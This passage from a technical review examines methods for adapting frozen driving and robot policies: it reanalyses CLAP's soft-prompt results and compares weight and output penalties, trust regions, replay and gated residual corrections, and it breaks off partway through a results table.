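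| Policy and frames | Frozen | Written hint | Ordinary prompt | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, rare | 2.125 | 2.137 | 1.835 | 1.426 |
| ReCogDrive, common | 1.007 | 1.010 | 0.927 | 0.934 |
| Alpamayo-R1.5, rare | 2.998 | 3.130 | 2.385 | 2.281 |
| Alpamayo-R1.5, common | 0.970 | 1.091 | 0.997 | 0.959 |
| DriveVLA-W0, rare | 2.116 | 2.581 | 1.895 | 1.804 |
| DriveVLA-W0, common | 1.011 | 1.409 | 1.024 | 0.989 |

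CLAP reduced rare-frame error by 33% on ReCogDrive, 24% on Alpamayo and 15% on DriveVLA, an average of 24%. It also slightly reduced common-frame error on all three. Written hints made Alpamayo and DriveVLA worse on both kinds of frame.

An ordinary prompt achieved much of CLAP's gain, cutting rare-frame error by 15% on average. CLAP's error was 41 cm lower than the prompt's on ReCogDrive, but only about 10 cm lower on each of the other two policies.

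As the overlap argument predicts, the ordinary prompt increased the error on common frames, but only by 2.7 cm for Alpamayo and 1.3 cm for DriveVLA. It reduced the error on rare frames by 61 cm and 22 cm, so it lowers the overall error when rare frames make up more than about 4% of Alpamayo's inputs or 6% of DriveVLA's. Rare frames make up around a fifth of these segments. The problem CLAP is meant to solve was therefore small on average in these experiments, but the paper doesn't report how many segments or individual common frames got worse.

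### The effect of selecting frames by error

Because the test labels depend on the frozen policy's error, regression to the mean should inflate the gain on rare frames and make common frames look worse. With CLAP, common frames looked better on all three policies, so selecting frames by error can't fully explain the results.

Selection could, however, explain the ordinary prompt's small losses, so the regressions that CLAP appears to prevent may not be real. If selection only shifts measured error from the rare group to the common one, and 18% of Alpamayo's frames are rare, a false gain of 12 cm on the rare frames would produce the whole 2.7 cm rise on the common ones. For DriveVLA, a false gain of 5 cm would be enough.

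The written hints are a rough check because they change the policy's input without any training. If the frozen policy's errors were mostly noise, ReCogDrive's rare-frame error should have fallen when it ran again with a hint, but it rose by 1.2 cm. The hints changed DriveVLA's paths much more, and its error rose by 47 cm on rare frames and 40 cm on common ones. A large selection effect would have limited the rise on rare frames. These results are mildly reassuring, although the hints may have been especially harmful on the rare frames they were written for.

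An average over all test frames is a better guide, since it doesn't depend on how anyone labelled them. The published overall averages have a problem of their own, though. If a share p of frames is rare, then

overall error = p × (rare error) + (1 − p) × (common error),

so the three errors published for each method determine p. For ReCogDrive, p comes out at 50% with the frozen policy, 51% with the ordinary prompt and 60% with CLAP. It should be the same each time if every method faced the same frames. The share can differ between policies, because the labels depend on each policy's errors, and the frozen results imply 18% for Alpamayo and 21% for DriveVLA. But the paper gives only one set of frame counts, which puts the share at 44% and matches none of the three.

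Using the frozen policy's share for every method gives these overall errors in metres:

| Policy | Frozen | Ordinary prompt | CLAP | CLAP as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 1.562 | 1.378 | 1.178 | 1.227 |
| Alpamayo-R1.5 | 1.342 | 1.252 | 1.201 | 1.185 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 1.243 | 1.207 | 1.160 | 1.146 |

When recalculated, CLAP's overall reduction is 25% on ReCogDrive (published as 21%), 10% on Alpamayo (published as 12%), and 7% on DriveVLA (published as 8%). The average stays at about 14%, so the inconsistency doesn't favour CLAP. These are probably the most trustworthy figures in the study, though some selection bias remains because the 42 segments were chosen partly for the frozen policies' errors. Recalculation can't fix the comparison if the shares differ because some methods were tested on different frames.

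### Which part of CLAP helps

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the method on ReCogDrive. The last column is the share of CLAP's full improvement on rare frames that each version achieved:

| Version | Rare frames | Common frames | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 2.125 m | 1.007 m | 0% |
| Ordinary prompt | 1.835 m | 0.927 m | 41% |
| CLAP with a random direction | 1.647 m | 0.999 m | 68% |
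| CLAP without stage 1 | 1.515 m | 0.938 m | 87% |
| Full CLAP | 1.426 m | 0.934 m | 100% |

Without stage 1, CLAP has no contrastive training or directional term and uses only the planning loss and the preservation term on common frames. This version still achieves 87% of the gain, so the contrastive direction, the most elaborate part of CLAP, accounts for at most 9 cm of it.

Even that 9 cm could come from the extra prompt vectors rather than the contrastive loss. Full CLAP uses two prompts of 50 vectors each, and removing stage 1 also removes one of them. Testing a version with 100 vectors and no contrastive loss would separate the two explanations.

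The preservation term seems to have had nearly the reverse of its intended effect. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the version with this term did 32 cm better on rare frames and 1 cm worse on common ones. The term might have prevented overfitting, since each segment has only about eight rare training frames. Some of the 32 cm may also come from a difference in loss. CLAP minimises ADE, the measure used in the test, whereas the ordinary prompts in the pilot minimised squared error, and those in the main experiments may have done so too. This explanation would fit with the missing-gradient problem described earlier, under which the preservation term would be zero throughout.

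A random direction did worse than no direction and lost nearly all of the improvement on common frames. This would be good evidence for the learned direction if it recurred over several training runs, but the paper reports only one result for each version and no spread between seeds.

Averaging over 42 segments removes some of the noise. If the error with one segment's prompt typically varied by 20% between seeds, the average over 42 equally weighted segments would vary by about 3%, and the difference between two such averages by a little over 4%. CLAP's 33% gain on ReCogDrive is far larger than that. The 6% gain from adding stage 1 is not much larger, and the ordinary prompt's losses of 1% to 3% on common frames are smaller. The 20% figure comes from the detection prompts discussed earlier, so the real noise could be smaller or larger.

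### Rain and dusk

A prompt trained on a few sunny drives might fail in other weather. To test this, Zhu and colleagues used an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to turn recorded frames into rain and dusk scenes. They tested prompts trained with and without edited frames, again on ReCogDrive:

| Version | Rare, original | Rare, edited | Common, original | Common, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 2.125 m | 2.284 m | 1.007 m | 1.154 m |
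| CLAP | 1.426 m | 1.877 m | 0.934 m | 1.178 m |
| CLAP trained with edited frames | 1.408 m | 1.291 m | 0.928 m | 1.072 m |

Without edited training frames, CLAP's gain on rare frames shrank from 33% to 18%, and CLAP did 2.4 cm worse than the frozen policy on common frames. This small regression is the only one full CLAP causes in the study, and it appears when the test images no longer resemble the training images. The preservation term applies only to the common frames used in training, so it may give little protection in new conditions.

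Adding edited frames to the training data removed the regression and cut rare-frame error to 1.291 m. This is lower than the error with the same prompts on the original images, even though the frozen policy did worse on the edited images. The same editor made the training and test images, so the prompts may have learned to handle the editor's style as well as rain and darkness. Photographs taken in real rain would be a fairer test.

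The edited frames also keep the path that the human driver took in the original weather. Careful drivers often slow down on wet roads, but a policy that did so would have a higher error here. The instructions to the editor were also less strict for rain. Every vehicle had to keep its exact position, shape and colour in the dusk edits, but the traffic only had to stay consistent in the rain edits.

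This test offers another check on selection, because the labels came from errors on the original images. Editing the images raised the frozen policy's error by 16 cm on rare frames and 15 cm on common ones. If the rare frames had been labeled rare mostly because of chance errors, their error should have risen much less.

### What a prompt learns about a place

CLAP trains and tests its prompts on the same stretches of road, so a prompt could lower the error by storing the usual path and speed there. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, show that this can work well on NAVSIM. They replaced a driving policy's camera images with stored features from up to ten earlier drives near the same spot. The policy still received its own speed, acceleration and navigation command, but no information about the current traffic.

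With memories but no cameras, the policy scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. ReCogDrive, which uses cameras, scores 90.8. Knowledge of the place was much less useful in closed-loop tests. On Bench2Drive, the policy scored 34.7 with memories and 61.0 with cameras. In another simulator that inserted extra road users, the scores were 28.1 and 53.8.

A CLAP prompt could encode similar knowledge from three drives through a work zone. The planned path would then move closer to the recorded one even if the policy had become no better at responding to cones. This would matter when a crew moved the cones or reopened the lane. Testing each prompt on drives recorded after such a change would show whether the policy had improved, but the study didn't do this.

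Löwens and colleagues also found that a camera-based policy did no worse in Pittsburgh after they removed that city from its training data, so a policy trained in the ordinary way doesn't seem to rely heavily on memorised places. This is weaker evidence that CLAP's prompts don't memorise places, because each prompt is trained on a single place.

Even a good prompt helps only after cars have recorded the place and someone has supplied better paths, so the first cars to reach a new work zone would still run the frozen policy. Some repairs do carry over between places, though. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) took a driving policy with separate low-rank adapters for four training areas, including two university campuses and a controlled test site, and tested it on three unfamiliar maps.

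Choosing the best existing adapter for each scene in hindsight reduced the largest sideways displacement by only 0.9 m on average. Further training on 20 scenes from one of the new maps, mixed with earlier data, reduced it from 12.4 m to 6.9 m across all three new maps, including the two that supplied no training scenes.

Other methods use location or appearance without training a new adapter for each place. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) retrieves street-level photographs of the next 100 metres and feeds them to the policy. This raised the scores of four policies on the second version of NAVSIM, from 24.7 to 32.4 for the weakest and from 48.9 to 49.6 for the strongest. The researchers trained each policy together with the new module instead of freezing the policy. Old photographs also would not show a new work zone. Mao and colleagues' proposed driving adapter selects prompts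 by cues such as visibility and traffic density, so it could in principle help on a road that no car in the fleet has recorded.

### Missing comparisons

Zhu and colleagues report only displacement error, although NAVSIM also provides a score for collisions, progress and staying on the road. They ran no closed-loop tests. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, strongly encourages developers to use closed-loop simulators alongside it.

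A policy can drive worse even when its open-loop error falls. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter on three cities and tested it on a fourth. With Singapore as the test city, sideways displacement fell by 35%, from 8.64 m to 5.60 m, but the closed-loop score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Closed-loop scores fell in all four cities, significantly in three. Driving in cities the adapter had never seen is harder than CLAP's task, but the result shows why a 24% reduction in ADE is not enough to conclude that a policy drives better.

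*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, now includes a closed-loop test in simulation. Two policies had nearly the same overall driving score in that test, but one made more progress and the other committed fewer infractions. Replaying recorded drives would not have shown that difference. CLAP's prompts are specific to certain real roads, so a team would have to train new ones for the simulated work zones.

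The study also has no low-rank adapter (LoRA) baseline, so it can't show whether prompts are the better choice. The comparison looks feasible, because *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) trained LoRAs on the vision-language part of Alpamayo-1.5, apparently the model CLAP used. Those LoRAs were trained to answer questions about motion, not to plan. A fair test would train a LoRA for each segment on the same frames, with the same planning loss and a penalty on changes to common frames.

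No independent replication or revised version of the study appears to have been published by early December 2026, and its code does not seem to be public.

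## Preservation penalties, trust regions and replay

Gradient projection and null-space editing restrict the directions in which training can change a policy. Other methods allow changes in any direction but penalize harmful ones, limit the size of each update, or keep training on old data.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on policies whose original weights also change. Only two of the main experiments below freeze the whole original model. One trains a soft prompt for a software agent, and the other trains a LoRA for a robot. The rest update some or all of the backbone, so their losses show what can happen when switching off an adapter can't restore the old policy. Adapter training could still use the same penalties or replay.

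### Penalties on weights

The simplest penalty adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ holds the original weights and λ sets the strength. It treats every parameter alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also takes into account how much each parameter matters to the old behaviour:

L = L_new + λ·Σ F_j(θ_j − θ₀_j)².

F_j is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to parameter j, measured on old data. If F_j is 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, changing the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as changing the second by 1.

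EWC approximates the curvature term ½ΔᵀHΔ but ignores interactions between parameters. If there are two parameters and every entry of H is 1, raising both by 1 increases the old loss by 2, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. EWC penalises both changes equally because it ignores the off-diagonal entries of H.

In a LoRA, B usually starts at zero, so F_j is initially zero for every entry of A. If a team measures F_j at that point, EWC will not penalize changes to A, even though A affects the output as soon as B is no longer zero.

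Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, apply the simple penalty to only one part of a VLA. They trained π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations with a single instruction, such as putting bread on a plate, then asked for something slightly different, such as putting an apple there. After ordinary fine-tuning, the policy often kept reaching for the bread. Their method, DeLock, penalises changes to the visual encoder's weights. At test time, it also runs the policy with both instructions and exaggerates the difference:

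v = v_old + w·(v_new − v_old),

where v is the policy's update to its planned actions and w is usually above 1.

On three tasks with new object names, the robot succeeded in 18 of 60 trials without the penalty, 43 with the visual encoder frozen and 55 with the penalty. All three versions used the test-time step. Letting the encoder change slightly therefore worked better than freezing it. On three tasks where the instruction named a new position, such as the left cup instead of the right one, the robot had no successes in 60 trials with the penalty alone and 38 with the test-time step added.

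### Recovery demonstrations and RECALL

*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) compared weight penalties with replay in a setting close to rare-case repair. The policy, π0-FAST, succeeded in 87.6% of trials on five simulated tasks but only 32.0% on five others. In each attempt at the harder five, a separate model flagged the first moment when the policy seemed uncertain, and an expert completed the task from that point.

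They fine-tuned the policy on these recovery demonstrations in several ways, with 50 test trials per task:

| Training | All tasks | Weak tasks | Strong tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Recovery data only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recovery data, very low learning rate | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Recovery data, EWC and very low learning rate | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
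| With replay of the weak tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| With replay of all ten tasks | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| With replay of the full original dataset | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on recovery data alone almost eliminated success on the weak tasks it was meant to improve. The recovery demonstrations start partway through a task, so the policy may have lost the ability to perform the early steps.

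The low learning rate and EWC preserved the strong tasks mainly because the policy hardly changed. The learning rate was a thousandth of the usual peak, and the best version without EWC came after only 100 steps. With EWC, the policy succeeded in 80 of 250 weak-task trials, the same number as before. The small gains on strong tasks may be luck, because Karli and Fitzgerald reported whichever saved copy did best in the test trials.

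The advantage of replay is also less certain than it appears in the table. Robot policies rescale their inputs and actions using statistics from the training data. The replay runs in the table recalculated these statistics, while the runs on recovery data alone seem to have kept the original ones. When Karli and Fitzgerald used full replay with the original statistics, overall success was 61.6%, about the same as with the low learning rate or EWC. New statistics alone were not enough, since full replay with ordinary demonstrations from the start of each task reached only 60.2%. Replay clearly prevented the collapse at the normal learning rate, but the large gain also depended on the recovery data and the new statistics.

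The choice of old data to replay also mattered. Replaying only the weak tasks lowered success on the strong ones to 83.6%, and adding EWC didn't reliably prevent this. A driving team that replays only old work-zone frames would similarly risk making its policy worse on ordinary roads.

### Penalties on outputs

Weights matter only through what the policy does, so a more direct penalty compares outputs:

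L = L_new + λ·(average of D(f₀(x), f(x))).

Here f₀ is the unadapted policy, f is the adapted one, and D is a measure of difference, such as the squared distance between two planned paths. When the whole backbone changes, computing f₀ requires a second copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues note in their study of π0 that this doubles memory use. With a frozen policy, the team can get f₀ by running the same model with the adapter turned off.

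As with ProGrad, the penalty works against the repair if it covers rare frames. Suppose that on a rare frame the desired position is a and the frozen policy's planned position is b. With squared errors, the total loss is lowest at

(a + λb) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a correction that should move the car one metre moves it only half a metre.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning*, show how damaging this conflict can be. They trained π0 on a series of simulated tasks, one after another. One of their comparison methods, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), applies the output penalty to the new task's own inputs:

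| Method | Score for learning new tasks | Success after the last task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.0 | 14.3% |
| EWC | 77.4 | 11.9% |
| LwF | 9.1 | 55.0% |
| Replay of 1% of old data | 85.4 | 66.5% |
| Replay and the new method | 87.8 | 77.7% |

With LwF, the policy learned almost nothing new at first. It improved on those tasks later, probably because this version also replayed old data.

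The new method pairs a camera image from the current task with an instruction from an earlier one. It runs a saved copy of the previous policy on this pair and trains the current policy to match the resulting actions. The expert's actions and the saved policy's actions are now training targets for different instructions, so they no longer conflict. On longer tasks in more varied scenes, the basic version gave no benefit, with 31.8% final success compared with 33.8% for replay alone. Success rose to 48.8% when Zhao and colleagues favoured images that seemed to contain the objects named in the instruction.

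A driving policy often gets the same instruction on rare and common frames, so changing the instruction wouldn't separate them. The team can instead apply the penalty only to common frames, as CLAP is meant to do with hidden states.

### Trust regions

A trust region limits how far each update can move a policy. In reinforcement learning, the usual version is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the probability of an action under the current policy, π, with its probability under the policy that collected the latest data, π_k:

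r = π(a|o) / π_k(a|o).

Let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a good action that started at a probability of 10% stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 12%.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each round of updates more than how much it changes overall. The policy collects new data after each round, so ten rounds could raise the same probability from 10% to about 62%. The limit also applies only to situations that arise in the new task, so it doesn't directly protect common inputs.

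Clipping still helped in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, where π0's success on other tasks was 39% with clipping and 3% without it. Clipped training noticeably changed about 15% of the parameters, half as many as fine-tuning did. Because the experiment updated the full policy, it doesn't show how much clipping would help if the backbone were frozen.

A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference policy limits how far the trained policy moves from it in total. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) added such a penalty to PPO while training a LoRA on a frozen OpenVLA. After a million steps, success was 93% in familiar conditions and 77% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 75% and 64% for PPO alone. PPO alone needed two million steps to do about as well.

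This is good evidence that such a penalty can speed up adapter training, but weak evidence about preservation. The reference was a policy already fine-tuned on the task, not the unadapted policy, and the penalty faded to zero by step 300,000. Poyarkov and colleagues also did not test whether the robot kept its skill at other tasks.

### Giving hard samples less weight

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts by a robot, so Zhang and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of clipping in training on demonstrations. Their method, Conservative Supervised Fine-Tuning (ConSFT), multiplies each sample's loss by

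ω = exp(−loss/τ).

The optimiser treats ω as a constant when it computes the gradient. With τ = 0.1, a sample with a loss of 0.05 has a weight of 0.61, and one with a loss of 0.5 has a weight of 0.007. The weighting therefore makes the easier sample's gradient 90 times larger relative to the harder one's than in ordinary training. During training, τ rises until nearly every sample has full weight.

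Success on the target tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning for most policies, though for GR00T it was 63% instead of 70%. ConSFT preserved more success on earlier tasks in every case:

| Policy and benchmark | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | ConSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 49% | 9% | 34% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 77% | 23% | 43% |
| GR00T, LIBERO | 89% | 49% | 59% |
| π0, RoboTwin | 44% | 14% | 28% |
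| π0.5, RoboTwin | 41% | 13% | 25% |

ConSFT's average advantage over fine-tuning in this table is 16 points, although the abstract gives it as over 20. ConSFT still lost about a third or more of the original success in every row.

After ordinary fine-tuning on tall test tubes, a physical robot could still find other objects, but its gripper closed too early and too high above them. Fine-tuning with ConSFT instead improved its performance on old tasks by about 20 points.

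The paper's mathematical argument for ConSFT is weaker than these results. Multiplying a gradient by a weight ω below 1 multiplies the estimated harm to old tasks by ω². This holds for a plain gradient step, but Zhang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If every sample's weight shrinks by the same factor, Adam largely cancels the change. The benefit therefore probably comes from weighting easy and hard samples differently.

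That difference creates a problem for rare cases, because a work-zone frame on which the policy plans a path through the cones has a high loss, and ConSFT gives it little weight early in training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ConSFT slows learning when a robot needs a fundamentally new skill. *Just Train Twice* instead gives more weight to the examples a model got wrong. However, low weights could help when a high loss comes from a bad label, which matters if a team has only eight rare frames.

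ConSFT also did better than the other protective methods in the study, but the comparison was not always fair. On LIBERO, π0 kept 24% success on earlier tasks with a LoRA, 18% with replay and 5% with an output penalty. The output penalty used the new task's inputs and a λ of 0.01, which in the formula above moves the best output just 1% of the way back towards the original. For replay, the researchers sampled evenly from the pretraining data, which may have contained few examples of the tasks they tested.

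### Training only on the steps that matter

Even in a difficult episode, a policy may need to change only a few decisions. *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) uses this idea to train a soft prompt of eight vectors for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a frozen language model that edits spreadsheets. A long written guide improves the agent, and the soft prompt is meant to have the same effect.

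They start with successful solutions written by a stronger model. For each token y in a solution, they run the frozen agent with and without the guide and calculate

G = log p_guide(y) − log p_plain(y).

G is positive when the guide makes the successful token more likely. The method multiplies G by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the guide changes the whole next-token distribution.

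Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the guide raises the probability of the right one from 20% to 80%, the score is about 0.27. A rise from 98% to 99% gives a score about 30,000 times smaller. The prompt learns to imitate the guided agent at the 10% of positions with the highest scores. At the other positions, a penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the plain agent.

The results on 280 spreadsheet tasks were:

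| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 97 (34.6%) |
| Prompt trained on whole solutions | 85 (30.4%) |
| Prompt trained on the top 10%, with the rest anchored | 103 (36.8%) |
| Prompt trained on the agent's own attempts | 107 (38.2%) |
| Full written guide | 118 (42.1%) |

Training on whole solutions made the agent worse, which is consistent with a prompt disturbing steps the agent already handles well. But the gain from 97 to 103 tasks could be chance. The comparison with whole-solution training is also confounded, because that prompt was trained to predict the solution's tokens and had no anchor. Removing only the anchor would show how much of the improvement came from preservation.

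Jiang and Wang report a larger gain when they train a separate prompt for each task. With these prompts, the agent solved 35 of 61 tasks (57.4%), compared with 26 for the frozen agent alone and 32 with the written guide. They don't describe a split between training and test tasks, but elsewhere they analyse 61 successful training solutions, the same as the number of tasks. This suggests that they tested each prompt on the task whose solution it was trained on. If so, the prompt could have stored part of the answer, and the result is weak evidence of improvement on new tasks.

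The idea could transfer to driving. A recording of a difficult work zone includes many ordinary frames before and after the cones, and a team could train the updated policy to stay close to the frozen policy's plans on those frames. This would protect ordinary driving near the work zone, but not on other kinds of road.

### Replay

Replay mixes old data into the new training data. If a share f of the training samples is old, training minimises

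(1 − f)·L_r + f·L_c.

Replay uses the actual loss on common cases, L_c, so it doesn't need EWC's rough estimate of curvature. The share f also sets the trade-off between rare and common cases. A half-and-half mixture gives them equal weight. If rare cases make up 2% of real driving, that weighting matches the team's goals only if a rare failure is about 49 times as bad as a common one.

Replaying a small amount of old data can be enough to prevent forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained all of π0.5's weights on a series of tasks with real robot arms. With one stored demonstration per earlier task, scores on those tasks fell by about 9 points after later training, but with roughly two per task by the end, they did not fall on average.

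The share of training batches drawn from stored data mattered more. When 5% of batches came from old tasks, scores on those tasks fell by 21 points. At 20%, they rose slightly. At 50%, they rose further, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

Teams without any old data can have the frozen policy generate it. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control* recorded ten attempts by the original policy at each old simulated task, including failures, and mixed them with demonstrations of new tasks. Success on old tasks was 70.6%, compared with 16.6% without the recorded attempts and 85.6% with stored expert demonstrations. But replay reduced success on versions of the new tasks with unfamiliar objects from 57.0% to 44.5%.

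If the policy's own outputs are the training targets, replay is the same as an output penalty on old inputs. The policy has to behave sensibly on those inputs. In a test on a physical robot, researchers used the original policy's predictions as targets for situations taken from expert demonstrations, and success fell to zero. They suggest that the situations were unfamiliar to the policy, or that its separate predictions were inconsistent over time. Common driving frames should be safer, since the frozen policy already handles them well.

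### Do pretrained robot policies resist forgetting?

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that large pretrained policies avoided the severe losses above, but only with replay. In its main experiments, which replayed 20% of each old task's data, π0 and GR00T learned ten simulated tasks in turn and forgot almost nothing, while small policies trained from scratch forgot much more. Without replay, the large policies forgot most of what they had learned.

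Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations underestimate forgetting. Simulated tasks resemble each other, the policy may have seen them in pretraining, and some studies calculate normalisation statistics using tasks the robot hasn't reached yet. All three are reasonable concerns. However, the two studies agree closely once runs with and without replay are separated. The table gives the average loss on earlier tasks in points, so a negative number is an improvement:

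| Experiment | No replay | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated object tasks | 70 | −1 |
| π0.5, real single-arm tasks | 81 | −2 |
| π0.5, real two-arm tasks | 69 | −2 |
| π0, simulated goal tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | 75 | 15 |

The studies average results over slightly different stages of training, and the real-robot scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful.

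Much of the remaining variation comes from how much old data is replayed. Zhao and colleagues replayed only 1%, which is why their policy still lost 15 points. In the simulation study, reducing replay from 20% to 2% raised the average loss from about zero to between 10 and 20 points. Small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50 points with 2% replay, so pretraining seems to make replay more effective. EWC hardly helped, lowering π0's loss on the object tasks from 70 to 61 points and slightly increasing GR00T's.

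The amount of replay needed also depends on how the tasks differ. When Zhu and colleagues alternated between single-arm and two-arm tasks, single-arm training badly damaged the two-arm skills at the usual level of replay. They had to replay old data more often and draw twice as many two-arm examples as single-arm ones. A driving team might likewise need to replay some common situations at a higher rate than they occur on the road.

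The simulation study also located the forgetting by combining parts of the policy from before and after training on a new task. Using the newer vision-language backbone caused more forgetting than using the newer action module. This supports freezing the backbone, although an adapter inside it could still change the same hidden states.

After losing skill at an old task, π0 regained its earlier peak with 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy often needed more steps than it had the first time. The robot would still fail at the old task until someone retrained it.

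## Gates and residual corrections

Penalties and replay are meant to make an adapter less harmful on common inputs. A gate that can recognise those inputs keeps the adapter off, so the effect it would have on them doesn't matter.

### The form of a gated correction

A residual policy is a small network that computes a residual correction. With a gate g, the robot executes

action = base action + g × correction.

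When g is 0, this is exactly the base action, whatever the correction would have been. When g is 1, the full correction applies.

*TacPilot* (2026), a system for robot arms with touch sensors, has one gate for the arm's motion and another for the gripper, so it can change the grip without changing the motion. It also limits each correction to a change of at most 0.25 per motion component, on a scale from −1 to 1, even if the gate opens when it shouldn't. A limit like this also restricts what a correction can repair. If a driving correction can move the planned path by only 25 cm, it can't steer a car a metre clear of a row of cones.

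A residual policy can also learn to leave the base action unchanged. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) recorded a person nudging a robot arm while its policy ran, and trained a residual policy on 50 such episodes for each of two tasks. For one task, they also included the moments without a nudge, labelled as zero correction. Success rose from 40% to 100% at standing books up on a shelf, and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt around two pulleys. Fine-tuning the original policy on correction data lowered success by 30 points on the book task and 15 on the belt task. Part of the residual policy's advantage came from a force sensor that the original policy lacked, since the best method without one scored 45 and 20 points lower than the residual policy.

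A network trained to output zero usually outputs something close to zero, so it still changes the robot's action slightly on common inputs. The change may be larger on unfamiliar inputs. In *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling*, Gong, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained ungated residual policies for simulated furniture assembly, with the parts starting in a narrow range of positions. When the parts started in a wider range of positions, the policies lost 77% to 92% of their earlier success. On one task, a standard residual policy fell from about 98% to 16%, while a frozen policy with no correction scored 24% at the wider range. The frozen policy may have been trained differently, however, and on the other two tasks the corrected policies still did better than the uncorrected ones.

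### When a gate helps overall

Let p be the share of inputs that are rare. The detection rate r is the share of rare inputs on which the gate opens, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of common inputs on which it opens. Suppose that an open gate raises success by G points on rare inputs and lowers it by H points on common ones. The overall success rate then changes by

p·r·G − (1 − p)·f·H.

This is positive when f is below p·r·G / ((1 − p)·H). With p = 1%, r = 0.8, G = 30 and H = 5, the limit is 0.24 / 4.95, or about 4.8%:

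| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Change in overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | +0.24 points |
| 80% | 1% | +0.19 points |
| 80% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | −0.75 points |
| 100% (adapter always on) | 100% | −4.65 points |

At the break-even point, the gate opens correctly on 0.8% of inputs and wrongly on 4.8%. Six out of seven openings are false alarms, but the gate does no net harm because each correct opening gains six times as much as a wrong one loses. For the same reason, it is best to open the gate whenever the probability that an input is rare exceeds H / (G + H), which is one in seven here. If a rare failure is ten times as bad as a common one, the limit on false alarms rises to about 48%.

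The formula treats G and H as fixed, but false alarms are mostly common inputs that resemble rare ones, such as an open road with a stack of cones on the verge. A correction could do more or less harm there than on an empty road, so a team should measure H on the common inputs where the gate opens. It should also measure G on the rare inputs that the gate detects, since those it misses may need the most help.

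### False alarms over many steps

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and false alarms add up. If each decision has an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, an episode of 100 decisions has a 26% chance of at least one.

A false alarm also affects later decisions, because it leaves the robot somewhere the frozen policy would not have taken it. When the gate closes, the frozen policy resumes from that new position, not from the robot's old path. A wrong correction early in a task can therefore cause a failure long after the gate has closed. The harm H has to include such failures, which a test that scores one action at a time would miss.

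Switching the adapter on or off during a task also needs testing. *GRAFT* (2026), which adjusts a robot's lower-body movements to the terrain, tests this by turning the adapter off and on again within one continuous simulation. No such test had been reported for the three earlier residual methods it discusses.

### Adaptive Residual Correction

*When, Where, and What to Correct*, published in October 2026, introduced Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), which learns from a person's interventions when to correct. The researchers trained and then froze a separate policy for each of three tasks on a humanoid robot's right arm: stacking trays, inserting a marker into a narrow groove, and stacking cups. They used about 55 demonstrations per task. The policies usually reached the right place and then failed because of small errors in the last few centimetres.

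For each task, a person watched eight to ten attempts and used a handheld controller to add small corrections when needed. ARC trains its gate using the five frames before each correction as positives and frames far from any correction as negatives. It doesn't use the frames during a correction as positives because by then the person has already changed the robot's position. In ten attempts with no human help, ARC's gate opened every time, while a gate trained on frames during corrections never opened.

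The same frames can be harmful when used to train the residual policy. Xu, Hou and colleagues, who had no gate, sampled more heavily from the moments just before a nudge, and their robot did worse. Those frames mostly taught the residual policy to do nothing just as a failure was approaching.

ARC also uses the corrections to narrow the search for a better action. The arm has seven joints, and ARC finds the few combinations of joint movements that account for most of the corrections' total squared size. Three combinations accounted for 97.3% of that total for the trays, and two accounted for 96.0% for the marker and 97.7% for the cups. The residual policy can only move the arm in these combinations.

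ARC then learns the corrections themselves by reinforcement learning. On each practice attempt, the robot tries one combination in one direction, and only while the gate is open. Training rewards success at the task and penalises large corrections. The person's corrections are not training targets at this stage. After two rounds of practice, the researchers tested ARC against the frozen policy and a network that imitated the person's corrections through the same gate:

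| Task | Frozen policy | Imitated corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7/12 | 3/12 | 12/12 |
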